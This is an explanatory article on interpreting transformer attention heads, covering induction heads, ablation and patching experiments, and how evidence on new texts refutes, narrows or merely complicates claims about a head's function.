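# When evidence refutes a claim about what an attention head does, and when it only complicates it

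## Attention heads and the experiments used to interpret them

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A large model has thousands of heads, and each one moves information from earlier places in a text to later ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often describe a single head by the task it performs, such as copying names or finding what came after a word the last time it appeared. They base these descriptions on running the model on some collection of texts. When they or others run it on different texts, the head often does something the description leaves out, or fails to behave as described. Such results can show that the description is false or only that it is incomplete, and telling which requires some knowledge of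 what a head is and what the experiments measure.

### One head, step by step

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens so far. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at a position rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the growing sum the residual stream, or more plainly, the "running state". Whatever one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. From the final running state, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

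A standard layer contains several attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The heads of one layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the running state. Because their outputs are added together, it is reasonable to talk about a single head separately.

A head has four matrices of learned weights. Three of them read the running state at a position and produce three short vectors there: a query, a key and a value. The query and the keys settle where the head attends, and the values are what it carries over. The fourth, the output matrix, converts the result back to the size of the running state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the computation in matrix form. For a single position $t$ it comes to

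$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j,$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is their length and $W_O$ is the output matrix. The weights $A_{t,j}$ are the head's attention pattern. They are never negative, and for each position $t$ they sum to one.

Take the three tokens "cats", "chase", "mice" and a toy head with $d = 4$, and compute its output at "mice".

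- The query at "mice" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys are (0, 3, 0, 1) for "cats", (1, 0, 1, 0) for "chase" and (1, 0, 0, 2) for "mice". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2, and dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 0, 2 and 1.
- Exponentiating gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11. The attention weights are therefore about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.
- The values are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). Their weighted sum is about (0.09, 2.66, 0.49, 0), mostly what the head read at "chase".
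- The output matrix turns those four numbers into a vector as long as the running state, and the model adds it at "mice".

Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices act as two. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices likewise form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. In a one-layer model, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, regardless of which preposition is attending.

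So a description of a head has to cover two things at once, which is one reason heads are harder to describe than neurons. A neuron produces one number at each position, so a researcher can collect the texts where that number is highest and look for what they share (though neurons, like heads, often respond to several unrelated things). On a text of 1,000 tokens, a head produces about half a million attention weights, one for each pairing of a position with itself or an earlier position, as well as 1,000 output vectors. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for browsing heads, adds that a head's behaviour depends on the full context. The weight on "chase" would fall if a better match appeared elsewhere in the text, even if nothing about "chase" changed. From the second layer on, the running state at "chase" also holds whatever earlier heads brought there,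 so the QK and OV circuits both use information from the whole preceding text.

When nothing in the text matches the query, the weights must still sum to one. Many heads then put the spare weight on the first token, often a special start marker, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the sink's share at 20 to 50 percent of all attention in some cases. The sink adds little to the head's output because its value vector is close to zero, an approximation that *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adopts from earlier analyses. If the scaled scores in the toy example were 5, 0 and 0, and the value vector at "cats" were zero, "cats" would take 0.987 of the weight and the weighted sum would shrink to about (0, 0.03, 0.01, 0).

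According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), models that never saw a start marker in training still form an attention sink at the first token, only slightly weaker. But a model that always saw the marker in training loses its sink when the experimenter leaves the marker out. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the first token kept much of the attention in several heads even when the model had a separate, learnable sink. It is less certain that a head attending to the first token is idle. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink holds global information about the input which shapes the output. The assumption that such a head does nothing is a good working one, but it should be checked when an important conclusion depends on it.

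### The induction head

The best-known claim about what an attention head does concerns the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models without MLPs. At a token that has occurred before, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If the text runs A B … A, the head raises the predicted probability of B.

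*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a study of one such two-layer model, illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. The passage contains "Mr. Dursley was the director of a firm …" and, some sentences later, "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits the surname into " D", "urs" and "ley", so the correct next token is "ley". The simplest mechanism that produces it needs two heads in different layers.

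1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At the first "ley" it reads "urs" and writes into the running state, in effect, "the token before this one was urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "urs". Its key at the first "ley" contains the note that the previous-token head left there. Query and key match, so most of the attention goes to "ley".
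3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "ley".

The induction head's keys describe the preceding token rather than the token at their own position, so a search for "urs" matches the position right after an earlier "urs". When the current token has not occurred before, there is no such match, and the head attends to the first token. This is the minimal version of the mechanism, and in that study's model it recovers only 35 percent of what the induction heads contribute to prediction.

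### What the experiments measure

Most claims about heads begin with a look at the attention pattern. On the Dursley passage, a plot for the induction head would show a strong weight from the second "urs" back to the first "ley". The plot shows where the head attended on that text, but not what it read there or whether that affected the output. Scaling each weight by the length of the value vector, as Elhage and colleagues do, helps with resting heads because it shrinks the plotted weight on positions whose value vectors are near zero. It does not help when the token at a position is a poor guide to what the running state holds. For example, Luger and colleagues found a head in the model Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related information at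 that "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, also recount older experiments in which quite different attention patterns gave the same predictions.

Reading a head's weights doesn't require choosing a text to run the model on. In a one-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues could multiply out the QK and OV circuits into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so they needed a summary. A matrix that copies should map many vectors to positive multiples of themselves, which means that its eigenvalues should be mostly positive. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. They don't treat the test as proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues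 and still lower the score of some tokens that it supposedly copies. The method is also weaker in larger models, because a head in a deep model reads the output of many earlier layers, including MLPs. The weights then show how the head would respond to any input, but not which inputs it receives.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors. For example, a researcher might train one on a head's outputs to predict whether the current token has occurred before. High accuracy means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up something correlated with repetition. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, to see how much of its accuracy comes from its capacity to fit any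 labels. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can delete the direction that the probe found and run the rest of the model. A drop in performance suggests that the model relied on that information, provided the deletion removed nothing else. If performance does not drop, the model may simply have a second copy.

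In ablation, the experimenter replaces a head's output and measures how much worse the model performs. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on some other text, which is called resampling. Zero is the crudest choice because it can push later layers into states that never arise in normal operation. The average is milder. Resampling inserts a vector that the head really does produce, but for a different text. These methods can give different estimates of how much a head matters. In the *causal scrubbing* study, the experimenters resampled the induction heads on tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The heads therefore contribute to prediction on those tokens, but the loss would have risen by the same amount if they made that contribution by some means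 other than induction. Kadem and Zheng note that ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. Even for necessity, a null result is ambiguous, because other heads may do the same work.

Activation patching uses the same operation with a carefully chosen second text. For example, an experimenter might run the model on the Dursley passage and on a copy in which the first mention reads "Mr. Smith". The copy has no earlier "urs", so the model is much less likely to predict "ley" after "Mrs. Durs". The experimenter then takes the induction head's output at the last position in the original run and inserts it into the run on the copy. If "ley" becomes likely again, that output is enough to restore the prediction in that run. Inserting the head's output from the copy into the original run tests whether the original output is necessary for the prediction. Either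 result concerns only the difference between the two texts, so it can't show how the model uses what they have in common. Path patching, a finer version, replaces only what one component passes to another, and could test whether the previous-token head affects the prediction through the induction head's keys.

### Two senses of "out of distribution"

All of these experiments except reading the weights need input text. An input is in-distribution when it resembles some reference body of text and out-of-distribution when it does not. These terms cause a good deal of confusion because, for a claim about a head, the reference text can be either the prompts on which researchers formed the claim or the text on which the model was trained.

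An input can differ from the prompts used to study a head and still be ordinary text for the model. Earlier work had studied one head in Haiku 3.5 on multiple-choice questions, where it picks out the correct answer. Luger and colleagues searched a broad sample of text for the passages on which this head was most active, and none of the top examples was a multiple-choice question.

Elhage and colleagues first saw their induction heads work on a paragraph from Harry Potter. They then tried a string of random tokens repeated three times, which they call "totally off distribution" because it is unlike ordinary prose or anything common in training. The heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can happen. The rule "A B … A, so B" works for any A and B, as long as the early part of the text is a fair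 guide to the later part. The paper defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, rather than by the two-head mechanism. A claim that a head meets this definition has therefore been tested on random strings, but not yet on ordinary English.

Another head in Haiku 3.5 shows how this problem usually arises. Researchers labelled it a line-width head because, at a line break, it attends to the previous line break and helps to compute the number of characters in the line. On a broader range of text, Luger and colleagues saw the same head attend from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Years and long words are common in text, so unusual inputs don't explain these results. The head still does what its label says at line breaks, but it does other things elsewhere. The claim "this head computes line width" could therefore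 be judged false, too narrow, or true but incomplete.

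## What a claim about a head's function says, and what contradicts it

The line-width head in Haiku 3.5 does what its label describes at line breaks, but does something else in "1776". Whether the label is wrong depends on what the researchers meant by it, which two or three words rarely make clear. The behaviour in "1776" doesn't contradict the claim that the head computes line width whenever it reaches a line break, but this one example may be enough to refute the claim that the head does nothing else.

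### The parts of a claim

A functional claim describes what a head does. A complete claim has five parts, which are easiest to see in the induction head.

- The scope is the set of inputs over which someone asserts the claim. It might be repeated random tokens, English prose or any text at all.
- The trigger is the condition in the input under which the head is supposed to act. For an induction head, the current token must have occurred before.
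- The operation is what the head then does. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and copies it.
- The effect is the resulting change in the model's output. The copied token becomes more likely to come next.
- The mechanism is the path through the network that makes the operation possible. In the minimal version, a previous-token head writes the information that the induction head's keys contain.

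Someone who says only that "head H is an induction head" has specified the operation fairly well and left most of the rest open.

A claim's scope has to include the model version as well as the inputs, because heads change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed heads through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A head that attends to the correct name and copies it is called a name mover. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 (layer 4, head 6, counting from zero) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating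 Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) list the published roles of the heads in that model's IOI circuit (the components that together carry out the task), and 4.6 is listed as an induction head. The two labels don't conflict if they describe the model at different points in training.

The trigger is also less clear than it looks. Olsson and colleagues often saw induction heads match several preceding tokens loosely instead of matching one exactly. They also give examples from larger models in which the earlier token is only similar to the current one, such as the same word in another language. Suppose a head attends from a French word to the word after its English equivalent. This counts as induction only if the trigger can be a similar token rather than an identical one.

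Papers can even use the same name for different operations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes an "induction score" from a head's attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, and separately measures attention to the token after that occurrence. The induction scores are low, although the task is an induction task. A head that always attended to the earlier occurrence would get a perfect score on this measure and zero on the usual one, which measures attention to the token after it.

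A claim about a head's effect can mean that the head raises the copied token's score, or it can be the larger claim that the head contributes to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) illustrates the difference. In eight small models, the top induction head put between 0.87 and 0.98 of its attention on the right token, against about 0.01 for a random head. The experimenters then replaced that head's output with zero and measured how much worse the model became at completing copied sequences. In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the damage clearly exceeded what they saw for 24 randomly chosen heads. In the GPT-2 models, it was weak or statistically insignificant. Other heads may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the GPT-2 heads are useless, but a researcher who has measured only the attention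 can't claim the larger effect. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) draws the same distinction, and finds that removing the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer hurts in-context learning more than removing the same number of random heads.

The two-head circuit is enough to produce induction in the small two-layer model, but Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. The term "induction head" is still associated with the simple version.

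### Two definitions of "induction head"

Researchers use the term "induction head" in two senses, which Variengien (2023) distinguishes in *Some common confusion about induction heads*. The mechanistic definition, from Elhage and colleagues, refers to the two-head arrangement they found in small models. The behavioural definition, from Olsson and colleagues, covers any head that passes two tests on a string of random tokens that appears twice, however the head is wired. Variengien objects that people often assume a head has the two-head wiring because it passed the tests.

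Olsson and colleagues admit that the first paper was vague about whether it meant a behaviour or a mechanism. It described a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They settled on behaviour because mechanisms are much harder to work out from the weights once a model has MLPs.

Elhage and colleagues could test the mechanism directly in the small model. An induction head's OV circuit should copy the token the head attends to, and its QK circuit should match identical tokens using the previous-token head's output. All of the induction heads scored near the maximum for both copying and matching on the eigenvalue test.

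The behavioural definition has a prefix-matching score and a copying score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the first. If a string of $N$ tokens appears twice in a row, and $a_{i,j}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}.$$

In the string A B C D E A B C D E, $N$ is 5 and the second A is at position 6. For that A, the formula uses the head's attention weight on position 2, which is the first B. If the head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 on the correct positions from the second A, B, C and D, its score is 0.8.

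The copying score measures whether the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to. The usual method is to multiply the head's output by the matrix that converts the running state into token scores, which gives the head's direct contribution to those scores.

A head can score well on prefix matching and badly on copying, or the reverse. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) computes both scores for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counts a head as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile on each. About 51 heads pass each threshold, but only seven pass both, compared with the two or three expected if the scores were unrelated. Most of this model's top 5% of heads for prefix matching are therefore outside the top 5% for copying.

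Many researchers now measure only prefix matching. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that an induction head should in principle show both prefix matching and copying, but uses prefix matching as a proxy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice because earlier pruning experiments suggested that nearly all heads copy to some degree, so a copying score doesn't separate induction heads from the rest very well. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides some evidence against relying on attention alone. It traces induction heads back to the training examples that promoted them, and the tracing worked less well with a measure of attention alone than with one that included what the head writes. Prefix matching may be a good way to find candidate induction heads, but it doesn't establish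 that they copy.

One result can rule out a head under one definition but not the other. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build an induction head in models whose running state contains position information. An earlier head finds the last occurrence of the current token and brings back its position, and a later head looks one place further on. Suppose H is the later head in such a pair, and disabling every previous-token head leaves its attention unchanged. H then isn't an induction head in the sense of the two-head mechanism, which requires a previous-token head, but it still qualifies under the behavioural definition because its scores are just as high.

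Conversely, a head could have the mechanism but fail the behavioural tests, although Variengien notes that a head with the mechanism passes them as well. Olsson and colleagues allow that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of token. A head with the two-head wiring whose QK circuit matched only names would score poorly on random strings, because few of the tokens would be names. It would not count as an induction head under the behavioural definition, even though it would still have the mechanism.

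Passing the behavioural tests also guarantees little about what a head does on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, according to Variengien, heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 are all in the top tenth on both scores. On the IOI task, however, 5.5 and 6.9 help to detect that "John" has occurred twice, while 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers. The last token of the IOI sentence, "to", has already occurred in "went to the store", so 9.9, an induction head by the behavioural definition, should attend to "the". It attends to "Mary" instead. In three similar prompts that Haklay and colleagues show, it put between 0.81 and 0.87 of its attention on the correct name, leaving the first token aside.

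### Five forms of the claim

Most claims about heads take one of five forms, which different evidence contradicts. Here F stands for the operation, such as induction.

**On these prompts, H does F.** Only a failure on those prompts contradicts this claim. A claim that H meets the behavioural definition has this form, with repeated random tokens as the prompts, so H's behaviour on English prose cannot show that it is false.

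**Whenever the trigger occurs, H does F.** This claim is conditional, so a counterexample must be an input within its scope where the trigger is present and H does not do F. What H does when the trigger is absent is irrelevant. Head 9.9 provides a counterexample, because "to" had occurred before and the head did not attend to the token that followed it.

**F is most of what H does.** This is a claim about a proportion, so no single case can contradict it. Testing it requires a count over a representative sample, and counting positions, attention weight or the head's effect on the model's loss can give different answers. Measured by loss, the minimal two-head mechanism is not most of what induction heads do, even in a small model, since it recovered only 35 percent of their contribution in the causal scrubbing study.

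**H does only F.** Any other behaviour by H that affects the model's output contradicts this claim. Elhage and colleagues came close to making it when they wrote that an induction head attends to the first token and does nothing if the current token has no earlier copy, because that addition makes their description cover everything the head does.

To contradict the claim that head H performs function F by a particular path, an experimenter has to show that F happens by another route, for example by blocking the path and finding that F continues. H's other behaviours are irrelevant to this claim.

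The conditional claim "whenever the trigger occurs, H does F" and the exclusive claim "H does only F" are logically independent. A head could do F at every trigger and other things between triggers, or it could do only F and still miss half of its triggers. Many arguments over a surprising observation arise because one person made the conditional claim and another took it as the exclusive one.

Suppose a head H is labeled an "induction head", and someone sees it attend from a double line break to an earlier single one. Many tokenizers have a separate token for each. If this one does, and no double line break has occurred before, then the current token is not a repeat and the trigger for induction is absent. If both line breaks were the same token, the trigger would be present, and H should attend to whatever came after the earlier one.

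| Claim | Verdict on this observation | What would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| On repeated random tokens, H does induction | Stands, since this text is outside the scope | Low scores on those strings |
| Whenever the current token has occurred before, H does induction | Stands, since the trigger is absent | A repeated token from which H attends elsewhere |
| Induction is most of what H does | Undecided | A representative count in which other behaviour outweighs induction |
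| H does only induction | Contradicted, if H's output here affects the model | Any other behaviour with an effect |
| H does induction by way of a previous-token head | Stands | Induction that continues after that path is blocked |

The condition on the exclusive claim is needed because the observation concerns only attention. If the value vector at the earlier line break is close to zero, attending there adds almost nothing to H's output, and the line break is just a resting position in place of the first token. That result would correct a detail in Elhage and colleagues' description, but it would not give H a second function. An ablation at that position would help settle whether H has one.

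Now suppose that both line breaks are the same token. The conditional claim is false as stated, because the trigger is present and H attended to the earlier line break instead of the token after it. The attention plots for the two cases could look identical. Under the score in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the second plot would count as evidence for calling H an induction head.

### Refuted, too broad, too narrow, incomplete or untested

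Interpretability has no agreed vocabulary for what an observation does to a claim. The following terms are working definitions and not standard usage.

- A claim is refuted if its scope and trigger were met and the predicted operation failed, in a sound test.
- It is too broad if it holds on only part of its stated scope.
- It is too narrow if its operation is a special case of a wider one that the head performs.
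- It is incomplete if it is true but the head also does something unrelated.
- It is untested if nobody has yet looked at an input that meets its scope and trigger.

A claim that is "too broad" is false as stated, even though the label sounds milder than "refuted". For example, it is false that head 9.9 attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token whenever there is one. The weaker claim that 9.9 does this on repeated random tokens survives, but it makes fewer predictions. A researcher who replaces the first claim with the second has retracted something, and should say so instead of presenting the change as a clarification. The word "refuted" on its own is best kept for claims that hold in no useful part of their scope.

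Researchers need to retract a claim that is too narrow or incomplete only if they also claimed that the head does nothing else. Haklay and colleagues' tables of published roles list head 9.9 as a name mover on the IOI task. On another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete an acronym for a phrase such as "Chief Executive Officer", they list it as a "letter mover" that copies capital letters from the words. Both descriptions can be true, and both look like special cases of copying whatever the head attends to. The acronym result contradicts "9.9 copies only names" but not "9.9 copies the correct name on IOI prompts". If the two behaviours had nothing in common, the name-mover claim would be incomplete but still true.

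The claim "F is most of what H does" is a partial exception, because it is a weaker claim of exclusivity. One extra behaviour doesn't contradict it, but enough of them will.

Two labels for a head can describe the same behaviour. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the IOI circuit and "year identification" heads in the circuit for a different task. In that task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. The heads attend from the final "17" to "32", which supplies the starting year. But "32" also followed the earlier "17", so an induction head should attend to it too. The new label describes what the rest of the model uses the information for, which adds to the account of the heads' effect but doesn't show that they perform a new operation.

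Untested claims are common and easy to mistake for claims that have survived testing. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) identifies heads in two Pythia models that help work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from its context, as in "marinated lamb". The paper leaves open whether the same heads also respond to "marinated pork", where the noun is unambiguous, so we can't yet say whether the claim "these heads disambiguate words" holds up or is too narrow. If they do respond, the claim is too narrow, because the heads relate nouns to their modifiers in general. If they don't, the claim has passed a test it could have failed.

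A claim can be both too broad and incomplete. Head 9.9's induction label, read as a claim about all text, is too broad because the head does not respond to some repeated tokens. The label may also be incomplete because the head moves names.

### When another explanation fits everything

A failed prediction is evidence against a claim about what a head does, but the claim can also be wrong about cases where its predictions came true.

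In the Dursley passage, the induction explanation is that the head attends to "ley" because "ley" followed "urs" earlier. But a simpler copying head might attend to any earlier token that could plausibly come next, and "ley" is a plausible continuation of "urs" for a model trained on text containing the name Dursley. Both explanations predict the same attention on this passage. Olsson and colleagues give this as their reason for defining induction heads on random tokens, where no token is a more plausible continuation than any other, so a head that relied only on plausibility would fail.

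Suppose a researcher has tested H only on ordinary prose and called it an induction head. Someone then finds a text in which "ley" occurs only at the end of a different surname, and H attends to it from "urs" anyway. Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the conditional claim, because the trigger for induction is absent. But the plausible-continuation explanation covers both this case and all the earlier ones, while induction covers only the earlier ones. If further tests give the same result, the better conclusion is that H was never doing induction, even on the passage where the induction account correctly predicted its attention. If H had instead turned out to have a second function, the induction claim would be incomplete, but its account of the earlier cases would still be true.

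It is still true that, on these prompts, H attended to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. But most people would have taken the claim to mean that H attended to that token *because* it followed the earlier occurrence, and that reading is refuted. It therefore helps to state the trigger as a cause, so that an experimenter can change it. Here the experimenter could keep "ley" in the text and move it away from "urs". Under the induction account, H's attention to "ley" should then disappear.

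A rival explanation of this sort can also fail. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* identifies ten heads that appear to carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. An ordinary induction head could produce the same results whenever the opinion and the answer share a token, because copying the token would look like deferring to the user. The paper therefore scores every head in the model for induction. The ten heads were not induction heads, so induction doesn't account for them.

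### The previous-token head that often attends elsewhere

Whether evidence contradicts a claim about a head can depend on the form of the claim, as a check by Haklay and colleagues on Pythia-160M shows. They used Claude Opus 4.1 to build an automated researcher that designed its own experiments on heads, and they compared its descriptions with published ones. The published label for head 2.6, which they attribute to Tigges and colleagues, was "previous-token head", but the automated researcher did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran Pythia-160M on 150 examples from the Pile, the text collection it was trained on. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases, and they question whether the label is right.

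The claim that head 2.6 attends to the previous token is false if it is meant to cover all text. It should hold at every position after the first, since each has a token before it, but in 58 percent of cases another token received the most attention. The texts were natural and of the kind the model was trained on, so they can't be dismissed as strange inputs.

The claim that attending to the previous token is *most* of what 2.6 does also fails if one counts cases, but it might hold by other measures. Tigges and colleagues score previous-token heads by their average attention weight on the previous token, which is different from how often that token gets the most weight. A head that puts 0.45 on the previous token and 0.5 on an attention sink at every position would have a high average, but the previous token would never get the most weight unless the experimenter excluded the sink. 2.6 might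 also affect the model's predictions mainly in the 42 percent, and a count of attention patterns can't rule that out. To contradict the exclusive claim about function and not just attention, someone would need to show that the head's output matters in the other 58 percent, which the count can't do either.

This check doesn't refute the claim about the IOI task. In Haklay and colleagues' table, the role of 2.6 is to carry information about the first mention of the repeated name to the next position, where induction heads use it. The head could do this reliably on IOI sentences and attend to other things in other text, so the Pile examples don't test the claim about IOI sentences. Whether a claim formed on such sentences should extend to other text is a separate question. The automated researcher's experiments are more relevant because they started from IOI prompts, and their inconsistent results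 are a good reason to repeat the count on those prompts. The check also doesn't show whether the induction heads depend on 2.6, which would require intervening on the path between them.

The label is too broad if it is about text in general, and the check does not test it if it is about the IOI task. Head 2.6 does tend to attend to the previous token, though. It attends to that token most 42 percent of the time, far more often than a head with no preference would, since there are usually many earlier tokens it could attend to. Nobody has yet explained what distinguishes the cases where it does this from the cases where it doesn't, and a good replacement for the label would have to include that distinction.

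Haklay and colleagues conclude that a single functional explanation can become ambiguous when a head shows a pattern on only some inputs. Stating the claim's scope removes most of the ambiguity for head 2.6, but it is less help with another of their checks. An earlier study of Llama-7B had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers" on a task where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. These heads are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues ran 500 examples of this task and checked whether each head attended most to the correct object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing its output with that from another prompt made the correct answer *more* likely. Some of the heads did not behave as value fetchers should. The label was made for this task, so narrowing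 the claim's scope can't make it true of those heads. It might still be true of the group if the original researchers meant only that the 40 heads fetch the value together.

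## Whether a claim made on one kind of text must hold on another

The count on the Pile is evidence against head 2.6's label only if a label based on IOI sentences should also hold on other text. The argument that it should has three steps.

1. Researchers want functional labels because labels predict what a head will do on inputs that nobody has tried.
2. A label asserted without limits makes such predictions for every input.
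3. When the head does something else on an unusual input, a prediction has failed, and the failure counts against the label.

People also want labels in order to explain what a model did. Someone who asks why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" wants an explanation of one completion, and an account of what the name movers did on that sentence may be enough. Even that account implies a prediction, which is that swapping the two names would change the answer. The disagreement is mostly about how far beyond the original prompts the predictions should hold.

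### The global story and the on-distribution story

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who worked on both of the original induction-head papers, wants explanations to hold on a wide range of inputs. He gave his reasons in an online exchange that included researchers from Redwood Research, the AI safety group that developed causal scrubbing. He cares most about whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those anyone has studied. Explanations that hold on a narrow set of inputs and fail elsewhere are therefore among his biggest worries about interpretability, and they worry him much more than explanations that apply to all inputs but are incomplete.

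Olah compared attention to protein binding, where a protein that binds strongly can block one that binds weakly. A biologist could describe this with a table of binding strengths, which Olah calls the "global story", or with a list of which proteins block which in practice, the "on-distribution story". The list is simpler and picks out what matters in the cell. But it has no entry for two proteins that never normally meet, so predicting which would block the other requires the table.

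Attention involves similar competition, because a head's weights must sum to one. Take a toy language with only four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, in which the model has to predict the last letter at Q. One of its heads might work like this:

| Token | Attention score from Q | What the head adds if it attends there |
|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | a higher score for T |
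| D | 0 | a higher score for F |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing |

A researcher who saw only strings beginning with A would conclude that this head predicts T after C and F after D, which is true for those strings. But on BCQ, the head puts nearly all its attention on B and adds nothing. A second head, which ignores C and D whenever A is present, supplies the F. Nothing in the researcher's description indicates that the first head behaves differently on BCQ, but anyone with the table could work that out without running the model on a string that begins with B.

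The critics in the exchange had used this toy language to make a different point, that one can't understand a one-layer model by reading individual rules, such as "C raises T", from its weights. That rule operates only when B is absent, so a reader of the weights also needs to know which tokens tend to occur together. The critics imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in Python code, attends strongly to the language's keywords and writes nothing. Someone who read only the entries for nouns would expect the head to suggest nouns in Python files too. The critics concluded that interpretability researchers should accept that their work depends on the data instead of trying to escape that dependence.

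Olah agreed that the rules compete, but did not think this made them the wrong description, just as blocking doesn't make it wrong to say that proteins have binding strengths. He also thought that a global story should yield an on-distribution one. A biologist who has the table, and knows which chemicals occur together, can work out the list. They can't work out the table from the list, because the list has no information about proteins that never came into contact. This seems the best argument for preferring a global story where one is available. But a global story may be very complicated, and restricting the inputs often makes a description short enough to understand.

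Olah's main example came from his early work at Anthropic, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He soon found several patterns and some partial explanations, but the explanations didn't hold when he went back to the full range of training text. The components he thought he understood were also doing other things, which were often most of what they did. He described the investigation as very casual and gave no figures, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also doesn't show that his explanations were false on arithmetic. In the terms of the previous section, it contradicts the claim that "arithmetic is most of what this component does" but not the claim that "on these prompts, this component does arithmetic".

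Others in the exchange defended narrow work, though not very strongly. One replied that the induction head is also a finding about a particular set of inputs, since the same heads do things other than induction. Olah partly disagreed, because he thinks most induction heads mainly do induction. A Redwood researcher largely accepted his concern, and doubted that studying a real model on a narrow task was much better than training a small model on that task and studying the small model. The researcher had skimmed at least 10,000 passages of web text, and thought the IOI task as usually formulated was far from central. Some questions are about a narrow set of inputs, such as why a model behaves strangely on certain prompts, but even there the researcher expected the answer would have to mention the model's broader behavior.

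Olah thought he might prefer the small model, because its training distribution is narrow enough for a researcher to study all of it. In a large model, other circuits probably share the same components and may become active as soon as the text changes. As an exception to his general view, he would accept an explanation that relied on the entire training distribution if there were a convincing theoretical reason to expect it to generalise.

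### Predicting behaviour on new inputs from a model's internals

If labels are supposed to predict behaviour on new inputs, it matters whether knowledge of a model's internals has ever predicted it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with single heads in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and measured how well the models predicted closing brackets. The head in the second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open.

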